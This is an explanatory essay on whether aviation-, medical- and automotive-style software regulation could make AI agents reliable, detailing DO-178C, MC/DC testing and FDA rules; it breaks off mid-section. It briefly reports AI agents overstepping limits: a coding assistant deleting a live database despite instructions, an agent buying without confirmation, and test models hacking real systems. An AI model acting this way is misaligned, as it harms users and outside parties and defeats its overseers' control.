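# Regulated safety-critical software and the case for mandated reliability in AI agents

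## How regulated software enters the argument about AI agents

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It runs airliner flight controls, railway signals, car brakes and much hospital equipment, and its makers must follow safety rules that don't apply to ordinary software such as word processors. Because much of it fails very rarely, people now cite it in a dispute about general-purpose AI agents. These are systems built on large AI models that use software tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages and placing orders, on tasks that nobody specified in advance. Agents still fail often, and people disagree about whether pressure from customers or legal requirements will make them more reliable.

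Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants companies to hold back products they are not confident in, but said, "The market forces are already there. We don't need any new laws," according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*.

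### Some terms, explained on an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse has typed in. Its software reads the keypad, drives the motor and sounds the alarms.

A pump is reliable if it keeps doing its job without failing, and safe if it does not hurt anyone. It can be one without the other. A pump that stops and sounds its alarm several times a night for no good reason is unreliable, but fairly safe as long as the drug can wait. If the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure, stopping is itself dangerous, so judging a pump's safety requires knowing its use. A pump that runs for ten years without a fault but delivers ten times the right dose when a nurse misses out a decimal point is reliable but unsafe. The same distinction applies to large systems. *Look to the Skies* (2026) recounts how bad data disrupted the radar and radio links of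 US air traffic control in 2026. The service failed, and the authorities kept aircraft on the ground across the country, with as many as 1.5 million passengers affected by the disruption. But the safety arrangements held, and more than 3,500 planes already in the air landed safely.

A requirement is a written statement of what the software must do, for instance that the pump must stop its motor within a second if air enters the line. Verification checks that the software meets its requirements, and validation checks that the requirements are the right ones. The pump with the tenfold dose may pass verification because nobody wrote a requirement that it refuse an absurd rate. In his 2011 review *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially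 all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors.

Assurance is the work that justifies confidence in a system, together with the evidence it produces. Engineers apply more of it where failure would be worse, so code that sets the motor's speed warrants far more than code that dims the screen. An integrity level is the grade of rigour that software needs, given how bad its failure would be. In aircraft, the grades run from Level A, for software whose failure could bring the aircraft down, to Level E, for software whose failure would not matter to the flight. Cars, railways and medical devices have their own scales.

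A regulatory regime is a standard together with the law, authority, inspections and penalties that give it force. Without these, a firm can ignore the standard.

### The argument

The argument begins with past failures of AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several, including an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without the user's confirmation. These failures caused financial loss or inconvenience, but no deaths.

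Some people find early, visible and costly failures reassuring because they expect customers to refuse bad agents and makers to have to learn control long before an agent could cause a catastrophe. Brooker (2026), an engineer, writes on his blog that an agent that often makes serious mistakes finds basically no users beyond a few true believers. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that people will stay in control of AI mainly for commercial reasons: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that commercial pressure may not be enough if a company is so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be no consolation, if a minor operator lets a dangerous agent escape, or if competition is fierce enough to override the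 usual caution. They want regulation to cover these cases.

The sceptic answers with the history of ordinary software. Businesses have lost money to crashes, corrupted data and break-ins for decades, yet the industry went on selling faulty products. An article that readers debated on Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the industry's principle over four decades as "field it fast and fix it later". If costly failures did not make word processors and operating systems reliable, the sceptic sees no reason to expect that they will make agents reliable. Microsoft is a partial exception. In the short paper *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), Dewi Daniels, an engineer who verifies aircraft software, calls it the most improved software company of the preceding decade and credits mathematical checking tools with a dramatic fall in Windows crashes. But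 that improvement came only after Microsoft had won its market.

Advocates of regulating AI agents point to aircraft and railway signalling, where software is also complex but has been more reliable than office software. Rushby wrote that no aircraft crash in passenger service had been ascribed to a software error, though this was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acted on false sensor readings. This record suggests that complex software need not be unreliable. Because the industries with good records also have strict rules, advocates conclude that such rules made autopilots reliable and would do the same for agents.

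Small failures teach makers to prevent large ones only if the two have common causes and there are enough small ones to learn from. *Security Mindset*, an essay that applies two decades of software security failures to AI, describes how programmers dealt with cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker plant code in someone else's web page. They took a long time to find a proper fix, trying many wrong ones and understanding the right one only after a great many examples. According to the essay, researchers working on much more capable AI probably won't get so many chances. Aviation offers no reassurance, because it also learnt from its crashes. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation made that point to The Straits Times and urged the AI industry not to wait for its own catastrophe.

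### Why buyers put up with faulty software

The standard explanation is economic. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that insecure systems result at least as much from bad incentives as from weak technology. That paper is about security, where an attacker looks for the flaw. A later survey by Anderson and Moore, *The Economics of Information Security*, extends the approach to dependability in general, including how a firm should divide its effort between programmers and testers.

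Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market to show what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. There are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be good or bad will pay the average, $2,000. At that price no owner of a good car will sell, buyers notice that only bad ones are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000. A software firm that spends heavily on removing defects is in the same position as the owner of a good car, because customers cannot see the difference and will not pay for it. Agents seem at least as hard to judge. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the usual benchmark score, an average success rate, does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often at random, or a formatting error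 from a deleted file.

Software companies often profit more from releasing early than from removing defects. Much software becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and is expensive for customers to leave once they have built their work around it. These conditions favour a single dominant firm, so companies have a strong reason to release early. Anderson summarises the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational in such markets. Daniels draws the same lesson from Ed Yourdon's interviews at Microsoft, that removing more defects could delay a product and let a competitor take its market share.

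Vendors also write the contract. A typical licence supplies the program "as is" and limits what the customer can claim if it fails. After the sale, vendors still decide when security patches arrive. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that only new licence terms could give buyers that power.

Finally, the losses fall on people who cannot prevent them. Anderson's evidence comes from disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer, who could almost never meet it, and the banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security than European ones, yet suffered much less fraud. Customers have almost no incentive to pay for security when the victims are other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer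 owner might pay $100 for software to protect himself but would hardly pay $1 to stop his machine from taking part in an attack on Amazon.

Harm to third parties may prove the most awkward problem for agents. The owner of a deleted database notices and complains, but a user whose agent completes a task by harming a stranger may never find out, or may be pleased. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) describes how models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into real-world systems in the summer of 2026 while trying to complete security exercises. Both companies had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, and the experts Axios consulted blamed preventable weaknesses in the test set-ups, so the incidents are poor evidence of how agents on sale behave. They do show harm to parties outside the firms that ran the tests.

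None of this shows that aviation-style rules are the remedy. If the problem is that the wrong party bears the loss, a law making AI companies pay for the damage would address it directly, and some American opponents of regulation now propose one. Gary Marcus (2026) supports such liability in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, but argues that it does not replace regulation and is pointless without suitable rules. Anderson gives reasons to distrust certificates. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the evaluator and so has a motive to look for a lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme satisfactory in none of them. Yet the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of its oversight of aircraft software to engineers employed by the manufacturers,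 and the record there is good, so who pays the inspector cannot by itself explain the difference.

### Three claims

The appeal to aircraft and railways bundles together claims that can fail separately.

The feasibility claim is that engineers can make complex software that fails very rarely. The most direct evidence on this comes from service records, which show how many hours the software has run and what went wrong. Reliability theory determines how much a clean record of a given length can prove, and accident investigations can reveal software faults that are listed under another cause in summary statistics. People may also mask software failures by intervening. Daniels cites a Boeing 777 that pitched violently after a fault in the unit supplying its flight data; the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. He worries that aviation has depended on its automation less than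 people in the field think.

The causal claim is that regulation, and not something else about these industries, made their software reliable. Even the best service records cannot settle this. Testing it requires comparing an industry before and after its rules, industries with strict and lax rules, or the same program checked to different levels of rigour. Daniels proposed an experiment of the last kind on open-source software because no public data existed on what DO-178B, the aircraft standard of the day, contributed. Rushby thought the standard was effective but wrote that it was "not known exactly how well it works, nor why". He listed other possible explanations for the reliability, including a few experienced firms with a culture of safety, designs that change slowly and the habit of investigating every accident.

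In early aviation, the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of commercial pressure. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) reports that stunt pilots in the United States had 179 accidents in 1923, with 85 deaths. The pilots feared federal licensing, but aircraft manufacturers asked for it because people who associated flying with death would not buy tickets. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The Act did not have an immediate effect, and Bauranov puts the rate at the end of the decade at 100 fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown.

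Self-driving cars pose the same puzzle today. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that without enough regulation and clear standards, companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety and commercial success go together, since the cautious Waymo leads while the more aggressive Cruise fell behind and closed. But they also say that losing its licence was a large part of why Cruise failed, so the outcome partly reflects a regulator's decision, not just customers' choices.

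The argument is that rules like those for safety-critical software could also make general-purpose AI agents reliable. Evidence for or against it has to come from the agents themselves and from the assumptions behind the existing rules. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, cites aviation as proof that a regulator can set a numerical limit, such as a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour for a function like flight control. It also notes that engineers can check deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, against strictly defined requirements, whereas neural networks work by statistical inference. An infusion pump has one job and a list of requirements, but an agent takes on tasks its makers never saw, so no list covers most of what it ought to do. Agents can also break explicit rules, as Replit's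 assistant did.

Measurements so far modestly support the transfer claim. Rabanser and colleagues adapted measures from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry and applied them to 15 models on two benchmarks. They tested whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs, withstands small changes in its surroundings and predicts its own errors. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. They scored safety separately, as one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a constraint and the average severity of the breach. They left it out of the overall figure because averaging would make an agent look too safe if it behaved well 99% of the time and caused a disaster in the remaining 1%. The study covers ordinary variation and faults, not deliberate attacks. Its results are in slight tension with the expectation of Narayanan and Kapoor,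 who co-wrote it, that business incentives will drive improvement, though they could fairly reply that the market works by keeping unreliable agents away from important tasks.

### Four regimes

Nearly all the evidence on these claims comes from the regulation of aircraft, medical devices, cars and railway signalling. The FAA or its European counterpart approves a whole aircraft or engine before it enters service, and manufacturers normally show that their software is acceptable by meeting DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B. Medical device makers generally follow the software standard IEC 62304, and the riskier products are reviewed before sale by the Food and Drug Administration in the United States or by a government-designated inspection body in the European Union. Carmakers work to ISO 26262, an industry standard that US law does not require. In the United States, they certify their own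 vehicles against federal rules, and the road-safety agency acts mainly afterwards, through recalls. Suppliers of railway signalling in Europe and many other places build to the standard EN 50128 or its successor, independent assessors examine the evidence, and a public authority authorises the system for use.

The four differ in how strict they are and how well they have worked. Rushby suspected that a single standard suits airliners, which all resemble one another, better than medical devices, which vary widely. Waymo has the best published safety results of any driverless fleet, but Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that it has had to recall the software on all of its vehicles.

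## What DO-178C requires of aircraft software

DO-178C sets out what the makers of aircraft software must achieve and what evidence they must keep. RTCA, a non-profit body in the United States, issued it in December 2011, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issues the same guidance as ED-12C. Committees of manufacturers, regulators and other interested parties have revised the 1982 original three times, and Rushby thinks this slow pace suits an industry whose aircraft change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the previous version, DO-178B, already struck the right balance between effort and confidence, so the revisers worked "without raising the bar". Evidence about software built to DO-178B therefore also bears on DO-178C.

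### How the severity of a failure sets the level

Some aircraft software turns a pull on the pilot's stick into an angle for the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. Before anyone writes that software, engineers list the ways the function could fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft. The elevator might stop responding, move to the wrong angle, or move without a command. Rushby notes that wrong and unintended actions are often worse than loss of function. If the elevator stops responding, the crew has whatever backup the designers provided, but an elevator that drives the nose hard down just after take-off can kill everyone on board.

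The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures into five classes by their effects. More severe failures must be rarer, down to about one in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic one. Designers must also assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic.

Designers meet this rule largely by duplicating computers, sensors and hydraulic systems and keeping them apart so that a fault in one cannot spread. Duplication protects against a burnt-out chip, but not against an error in a program that every computer runs, because the error will affect them all at once. Engineers can't rely on testing to remove such errors. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can identify all of its states, or impractical, because there are too many tests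 to run. For such systems it accepts development assurance, meaning planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code.

For software, the level sets how rigorous that work must be. A failure of the elevator command can be catastrophic, so its software is Level A. Code in the same aircraft that only records temperatures for the mechanics might be Level D. Modern aircraft often run programs of different levels on one computer, and the system must isolate them so that a fault in a less critical program can't corrupt a more critical one.

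The DO-178C counts below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, and the DO-178B counts come from Rushby. The independence figures are one vendor's tally, so they are best treated as approximate.

| Level | What a failure could do | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, needing an independent check | How much of the code the tests must reach |
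|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kill several people, usually with loss of the aircraft | 66 | 71 | 33 | Every statement and decision, plus MC/DC |
| B | Kill or seriously injure a few people, or overwhelm the crew | 65 | 69 | 21 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Sharply raise the crew's workload, possibly with injuries | 57 | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Slightly raise the crew's workload | 28 | 26 | 5 | No measurement of the code |
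| E | Cause inconvenience at most | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is a result that the makers must achieve, such as agreement between the code and the detailed requirements. DO-178C mostly leaves the choice of method to them. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* counts 43 verification objectives among the 71. The others cover planning, development, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority. Some of the objectives added since DO-178B cover parameter data, which are files that change how the software behaves without changing the program.

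Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, although the FAA tolerates hazardous failures a hundred times as often as catastrophic ones. Level A adds MC/DC and a check on any machine code from the compiler that can't be traced to the source code. The two levels differ more in how much of the checking must be independent. The largest drop in objectives, from 62 to 26, is between Levels C and D. At Level D, developers must still test the software against its requirements, but they don't have to measure how much of the code those tests reach.

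Independence requires a different person but not a different company. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, by LDRA, another toolmaker, explains that if a programmer misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and its test, the test will confirm the misreading. Whoever writes tests from the detailed requirements must therefore not have written the code. A suitably qualified tool can take the place of the second person.

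### Requirements, tracing and control of changes

The software team starts from system requirements, for instance that the elevator must follow the pilot's command without moving far enough to overload the tail. From these it writes high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do as seen from outside. It then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. In the elevator program, a high-level requirement might limit the commanded angle to 25 degrees. Its low-level requirements would specify which variable holds the angle and what the program does when the value exceeds the limit.

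These items must trace to one another in both directions. Each system requirement that the software implements must lead down to high-level requirements, then low-level requirements, then code, and each requirement must also lead to its tests. A gap here means that somebody forgot to build or test something. All code must also lead back up to a requirement, because code without one might do something in flight that nobody asked for.

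Some requirements, such as the order in which the program reads its sensors, have no parent because they arise from the design of the software. Rushby explains that the effect of these "derived requirements" on safety has to be considered at the system level. A choice that looks like a programming detail to the software team may create a hazard that only the system engineers can recognise.

This evidence is useful only if it describes the version of the program in the aircraft. Configuration management is meant to ensure that it does, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists its parts. The team identifies every item and version, establishes baselines, records and tracks problems, reviews changes, and archives what it releases. It also controls the compiler and other tools so that it can rebuild the same program years later.

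When a team modifies FAA-approved software, it must work out which parts the change affects and how much to verify again. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) adds conditions for software that mechanics load into an aircraft in service. The software needs protection against corruption and partial loading, mechanics must be able to verify the part number of the loaded software, and safeguards must stop anyone from accidentally enabling the loading function in flight.

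### Why tests come from requirements and coverage from code

Testers must derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. A test written from the code could pass even if the code doesn't meet the requirements. From Level C upwards, testers must also feed the program abnormal inputs, such as an impossible sensor reading, and show that it does not malfunction.

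Engineers measure coverage as a substitute for an objective test measure of software quality, which nobody had found when Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues wrote *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001). They explain that the statistical methods used to assure the quality of physical devices don't carry over to software. Testing every possible input is rarely feasible, so coverage serves as one indication of whether the testing was complete. The four worked at NASA, the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA, and had used and enforced the criterion themselves.

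### MC/DC on one decision

Suppose the elevator program should obey the autopilot only if at least one of two attitude sensors is working and the autopilot is engaged. Let A mean that sensor 1 is working, B that sensor 2 is working and C that the autopilot is engaged. The program then obeys the autopilot when this decision is true:

(A or B) and C

Its three conditions, A, B and C, can each be true or false, so there are eight combinations. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, satisfy the weaker criteria because they make each condition and the whole decision take both values. But they give no evidence that any one condition affects the result on its own. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", making the decision "(A or B) or C", both tests would still pass.

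Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the testers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | A: sensor 1 works | B: sensor 2 works | C: autopilot engaged | Obey the autopilot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | True | Yes |
| 3 | False | False | True | No |
| 4 | True | False | False | No |

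Tests 1 and 3 show the effect of A, because only A differs between them and the outcome changes. Tests 2 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. These tests now catch the mistyped "or", because the faulty program would obey the autopilot in test 3, with both sensors dead, and in test 4, with the autopilot off.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) avoids more tests as the number of conditions in a decision grows. A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but n + 1 tests are enough for MC/DC if each condition appears only once. With ten conditions, that means 11 tests instead of 1,024. NASA recommends MC/DC where running every combination is not practical.

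A condition that appears twice in a decision is awkward to test. In "(A and B) or (not A and C)", changing one A also changes the other. Such decisions are rare in aircraft software. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) cites an analysis of large avionics programs in which only 70 of 20,256 decisions repeated a condition.

High coverage cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer had forgotten the autopilot condition, the decision in the code would be "A or B". Tests 1, 2 and 3 would achieve full MC/DC on that faulty code, and all three would pass. Only test 4 would expose the error, and a tester would think of it only because the requirement mentions the autopilot.

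Rushby points out that MC/DC has uses beyond thorough testing. Tests derived from requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are almost as detailed as the code, so teams must write detailed requirements to meet the criterion. MC/DC also exposes code that no requirements-based test can run. That code may have no purpose, but a situation the requirements didn't anticipate could still trigger it in flight.

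Experiments are needed to show how many faults MC/DC finds in practice, but Rushby's point already matters for any firm that wants to replace it. DO-178B let an applicant propose another method if it served the "intent" of the objective, but mostly did not record what that intent was. A cheaper technique that tested the code just as thoroughly might remove the pressure to write detailed requirements without anyone noticing.

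### Who approves what

In the United States, the binding rule is a federal regulation on aircraft systems that requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable and never result from a single failure. The FAA describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software complies. The FAA does not make using it mandatory, but an applicant who chooses to use it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the standard the same status in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

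Applicants who want to take another route must justify it. The FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) set out what they had to address and document. The regime therefore allows innovation in principle, but in practice an alternative has to match a standard whose reasoning is largely unwritten. Rushby would like future versions of the standard to include the full argument connecting the evidence to safety.

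The FAA certifies only the whole aircraft, not the elevator software on its own, because many hazards arise when supposedly separate systems interact. Rushby cites an incident in which false signals from the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, caused flaps on the front of the wings to retract during take-off. Examining either system alone might not have revealed the problem. Certifying only whole aircraft leads to repeated work. Makers of some reusable software, such as operating systems, can carry their evidence from one aircraft project to another, but they can't get the software certified separately.

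To get approval, the makers first write a plan that describes the software, its level and how they will meet each objective, and they seek the authority's agreement before doing most of the work. They submit a few documents and keep the rest available for the FAA to inspect on request. DO-178C describes 22 kinds of record, including plans, source code and problem reports.

The manufacturers' own engineers, whom the FAA approves as designated engineering representatives, do much of the checking. They follow a project from the start and review its plans, development, verification and final evidence at set stages. The FAA can stay out of the liaison on a project's software entirely, in which case the manufacturer meets the objectives for dealing with the authority by producing the required documents.

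Rushby acknowledges that this arrangement can look like a conflict of interest, but he argues that an engineer inside the company may know the system better than any visiting inspector, and that delegation puts far more people on the work than the FAA could. European authorities instead charge applicants a fee to pay for oversight. In 2011, Rushby was worried that manufacturers had begun to outsource software to firms in countries with no tradition of a safety culture. The representatives there were outside consultants who might lack inside knowledge, and the manufacturers were watching their suppliers less closely than before. If delegation works because of the experience and culture of a few established firms, it could fail elsewhere.

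### Formal methods

Testing samples a program's behaviour, while formal methods use mathematics to prove that a program, or a model of it, has some property for every possible input. For the elevator, an engineer might prove that no combination of stick movements and sensor readings ever produces a command above 25 degrees. Some aircraft makers used such proofs under DO-178B, but they struggled to get credit for them, meaning permission to drop the tests that the proofs made redundant, partly because much of the guidance on verification used the word "test". Under DO-333, a supplement issued with DO-178C to address this, an applicant who wants credit must show that the model represents the software conservatively and that the analysis is sound, meaning that it may raise false alarms but will not miss an error of the kind it looks for. The applicant applies the supplement together with DO-178C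 and explains in the plan which objectives the proofs will satisfy. Replacing tests remains difficult, because a proof of correctness does not by itself serve the other purposes that Rushby found in MC/DC.

### What the standard takes as given

DO-178C requires software to be verified against its requirements, but it takes the system requirements as given. Suppose the system engineers limit the elevator to 25 degrees when a heavily loaded aircraft needs 28 to raise its nose for landing. The software team can meet all 71 objectives, and the aircraft will still lack the elevator travel it needs to land.

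System engineers are responsible for finding that error. The FAA expects them to validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and it recognises a separate guideline, ARP 4754, for doing so. Rushby, who traced nearly all failures of flight software to faulty requirements, suspected a weakness in the handover between the system and software processes, even though DO-178B already required evidence that the software requirements complied with the system requirements.

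System requirements also rest on assumptions about people. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew error. If pilots can recognise a failure and the response doesn't overload them, the safety analysis may assume that they respond correctly. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. Rushby adds that software certification did not cover confusing automation, such as an autopilot whose current mode the crew misunderstands, even though poor design often causes the confusion.

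One of Rushby's remedies is a small, separate monitoring program that checks the system in flight against the original safety requirements, not the software requirements derived from them. If the elevator software violated a safety requirement, the monitor would raise an alarm and other systems would ignore the software's output. The result would be a loss of function, which designers can cover with a backup, rather than a dangerous wrong action. Because such a monitor can be very simple, he thinks DO-178B, perhaps together with formal proof, could justify strong confidence in it.

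## What the rules for medical devices, cars and railway signalling require

Engineers who build medical devices, cars and railway signals grade their software by the harm it could do, as aircraft makers do. But the three industries differ in who checks the work and when, and in whether the law requires companies to follow the industry's standard.

### Two routes to market for a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes under a 1976 law. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, follow general rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing. Class II devices also need special controls, such as a performance standard or surveillance after sale. Class III is mainly for devices that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk, such as pacemakers. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists infusion pumps as Class II, although a faulty pump can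 kill a patient.

Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), a notification that the maker files at least 90 days before sale. It compares the new device with a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Under the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. A pump with a touch screen in place of a keypad might pass if the maker had good evidence about typing errors. The maker can't sell the device until the FDA issues an order finding it "substantially equivalent" to the predicate.

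This standard is relative because the FDA relies in part on its earlier judgement of the predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older device. The chain can end at a product that was on sale before the 1976 law and never had to pass a review under it. Small differences, each acceptable, could add up to a large one. The FDA answers that when differences from the predicate could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, makers must supply more evidence as those differences grow.

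A new kind of device with no suitable predicate falls into Class III automatically. If its risk is low enough, the maker can ask the FDA to put it in a lower class through the De Novo process. Otherwise the maker needs premarket approval, which the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as the most stringent type of application. A few Class III device types that predate the 1976 law can still use a 510(k).

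Premarket approval requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The application contains laboratory studies and usually clinical trials, with data on every patient, complication and device failure. The FDA also reviews the maker's quality system. The clinical trials mainly test the treatment, and a software fault that harms one patient in a hundred thousand will probably not show up in a trial of several hundred. Even on this route, confidence in the software therefore depends largely on how the maker built and tested it.

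### How the maker must work

The quality system rule applies to the company, not just to one product. Since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485:2016. The previous rule used "design controls" to mean the steps a maker must follow when designing a device. The new rule drops the term, but ISO 13485 contains the same steps in its clause on design and development, and the FDA considers the old and new rules substantially similar.

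A pump maker must first plan the design and write down what the pump has to do, including what the risk analysis shows to be necessary. It then designs the pump, reviews the design at planned stages and verifies that the result meets the written requirements. It must also validate the pump, which should include trying the finished device in conditions like those of a real ward. The maker must control every later change and keep a file on the whole design. Most simple Class I devices are exempt from these steps, unless they are automated with software.

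The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* now lets inspectors read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule let companies withhold. Auditors who expect an inspector to read their reports may write less frankly. The FDA points out that manufacturers already have to give these documents to other regulators. It schedules inspections by risk and does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of an inspection.

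For the software itself, most makers follow IEC 62304, an international standard for the whole life of a program, from planning to maintenance. It has three safety classes:

- Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk.
- Class B software could contribute to an injury, but not a serious one.
- Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury.

Until the makers choose a class, they must treat the software as Class C. For every class they must write requirements, test the software against them, manage risks, control versions and investigate reported problems. Class B adds a documented architecture, checks on each unit of code and tests of the units as they are combined. Class C adds a detailed design for each unit and its interfaces, and a check of that design before programmers rely on it. In the pump, the code that sets the motor speed would normally be Class C,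 but the makers could put a usage log in a lower class if they isolate it properly.

Unlike DO-178C, IEC 62304 sets no target for how much of the code the tests must reach. It also does not cover validation of the finished device, so the pump with the tenfold dose could still meet the standard.

### What the FDA sees of the software

The FDA's guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends what device makers should submit, but does not tell them how to develop their software. It is not binding, and makers can offer other evidence that satisfies the law. It sets two levels of documentation. Enhanced documentation applies where a software flaw could create a situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, and Basic documentation applies elsewhere. Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras (2023), in *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software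 Functions, Final Guidance*, give a forehead thermometer as an example of Basic and a hospital ventilator as an example of Enhanced. Infusion pumps generally call for Enhanced documentation.

The FDA's levels and the IEC 62304 classes don't always match. The FDA asks makers to judge the risk before considering any safeguards, but IEC 62304 lets them count safeguards outside the software. If a mechanical valve in the pump limits the flow whatever the software does, the makers might move the software from Class C to Class B, but they would still have to submit the Enhanced documents to the FDA.

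At both levels, reviewers receive a description of the software, the risk management file, the requirements, architecture diagrams, a system test report and a history of the tested versions. They also get a list of known bugs that the maker has decided not to fix, with the reasons. Enhanced documentation adds the detailed design and the unit and integration test reports. Makers may either describe their development practices or declare that they conform to IEC 62304. Fulmer and colleagues' list does not include source code, although the FDA can request further information.

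The file is meant to let a reviewer trace each hazard through to a test. For example, the risk assessment for air in the pump's line links to the requirement that the motor stop, which links to the design and to tests of the air sensor's code and of the whole pump. The FDA prefers that makers remove a hazard by design. Its second choice is automatic protection, such as an alarm, and its last is warnings and training.

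The FDA acknowledges on its page about infusion pump research that assessing the development process gives "only indirect insight" into the quality of the resulting software, and that tests can't cover a complex system completely. A modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code. FDA researchers therefore worked with the University of Pennsylvania and others on a model pump whose safety properties makers could check mathematically and adapt. They also promoted static analysis, in which a tool checks the possible paths through source code for errors without running it. One such error is writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it, which can corrupt data that another part of the program needs. In its *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers*, the FDA offered to run this analysis on makers' software, but only if they volunteered.

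Because pumps had a particular history of design faults, the FDA (2014) also recommended that their makers submit a safety assurance case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In it, the pump's maker must explain why the evidence shows that the pump is safe enough, whereas DO-178C leaves that reasoning mostly implicit in its objectives.

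Makers often improve software after release, and a change that could significantly affect safety may need a new submission. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for specified changes in advance. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it keeps to the plan.

After sale, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Companies normally start recalls themselves, and the FDA orders one only in rare cases where a company fails to act (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). Makers that sell in the European Union pay the inspection bodies (called notified bodies) that certify riskier devices, so Anderson's worry about lenient evaluators applies here too.

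### How a car's braking gets its grade

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems, first appeared in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. Its grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), run from A to D, with D the strictest. A rating of "QM", for quality management, is below A and means the firm's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when the radar and camera detect an obstacle. One possible malfunction is full braking with nothing ahead. On an empty road this might only frighten the driver, so the engineers must assess the malfunction in a specific driving situation. One such situation is driving on a motorway at 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second, with another vehicle 30 metres behind.

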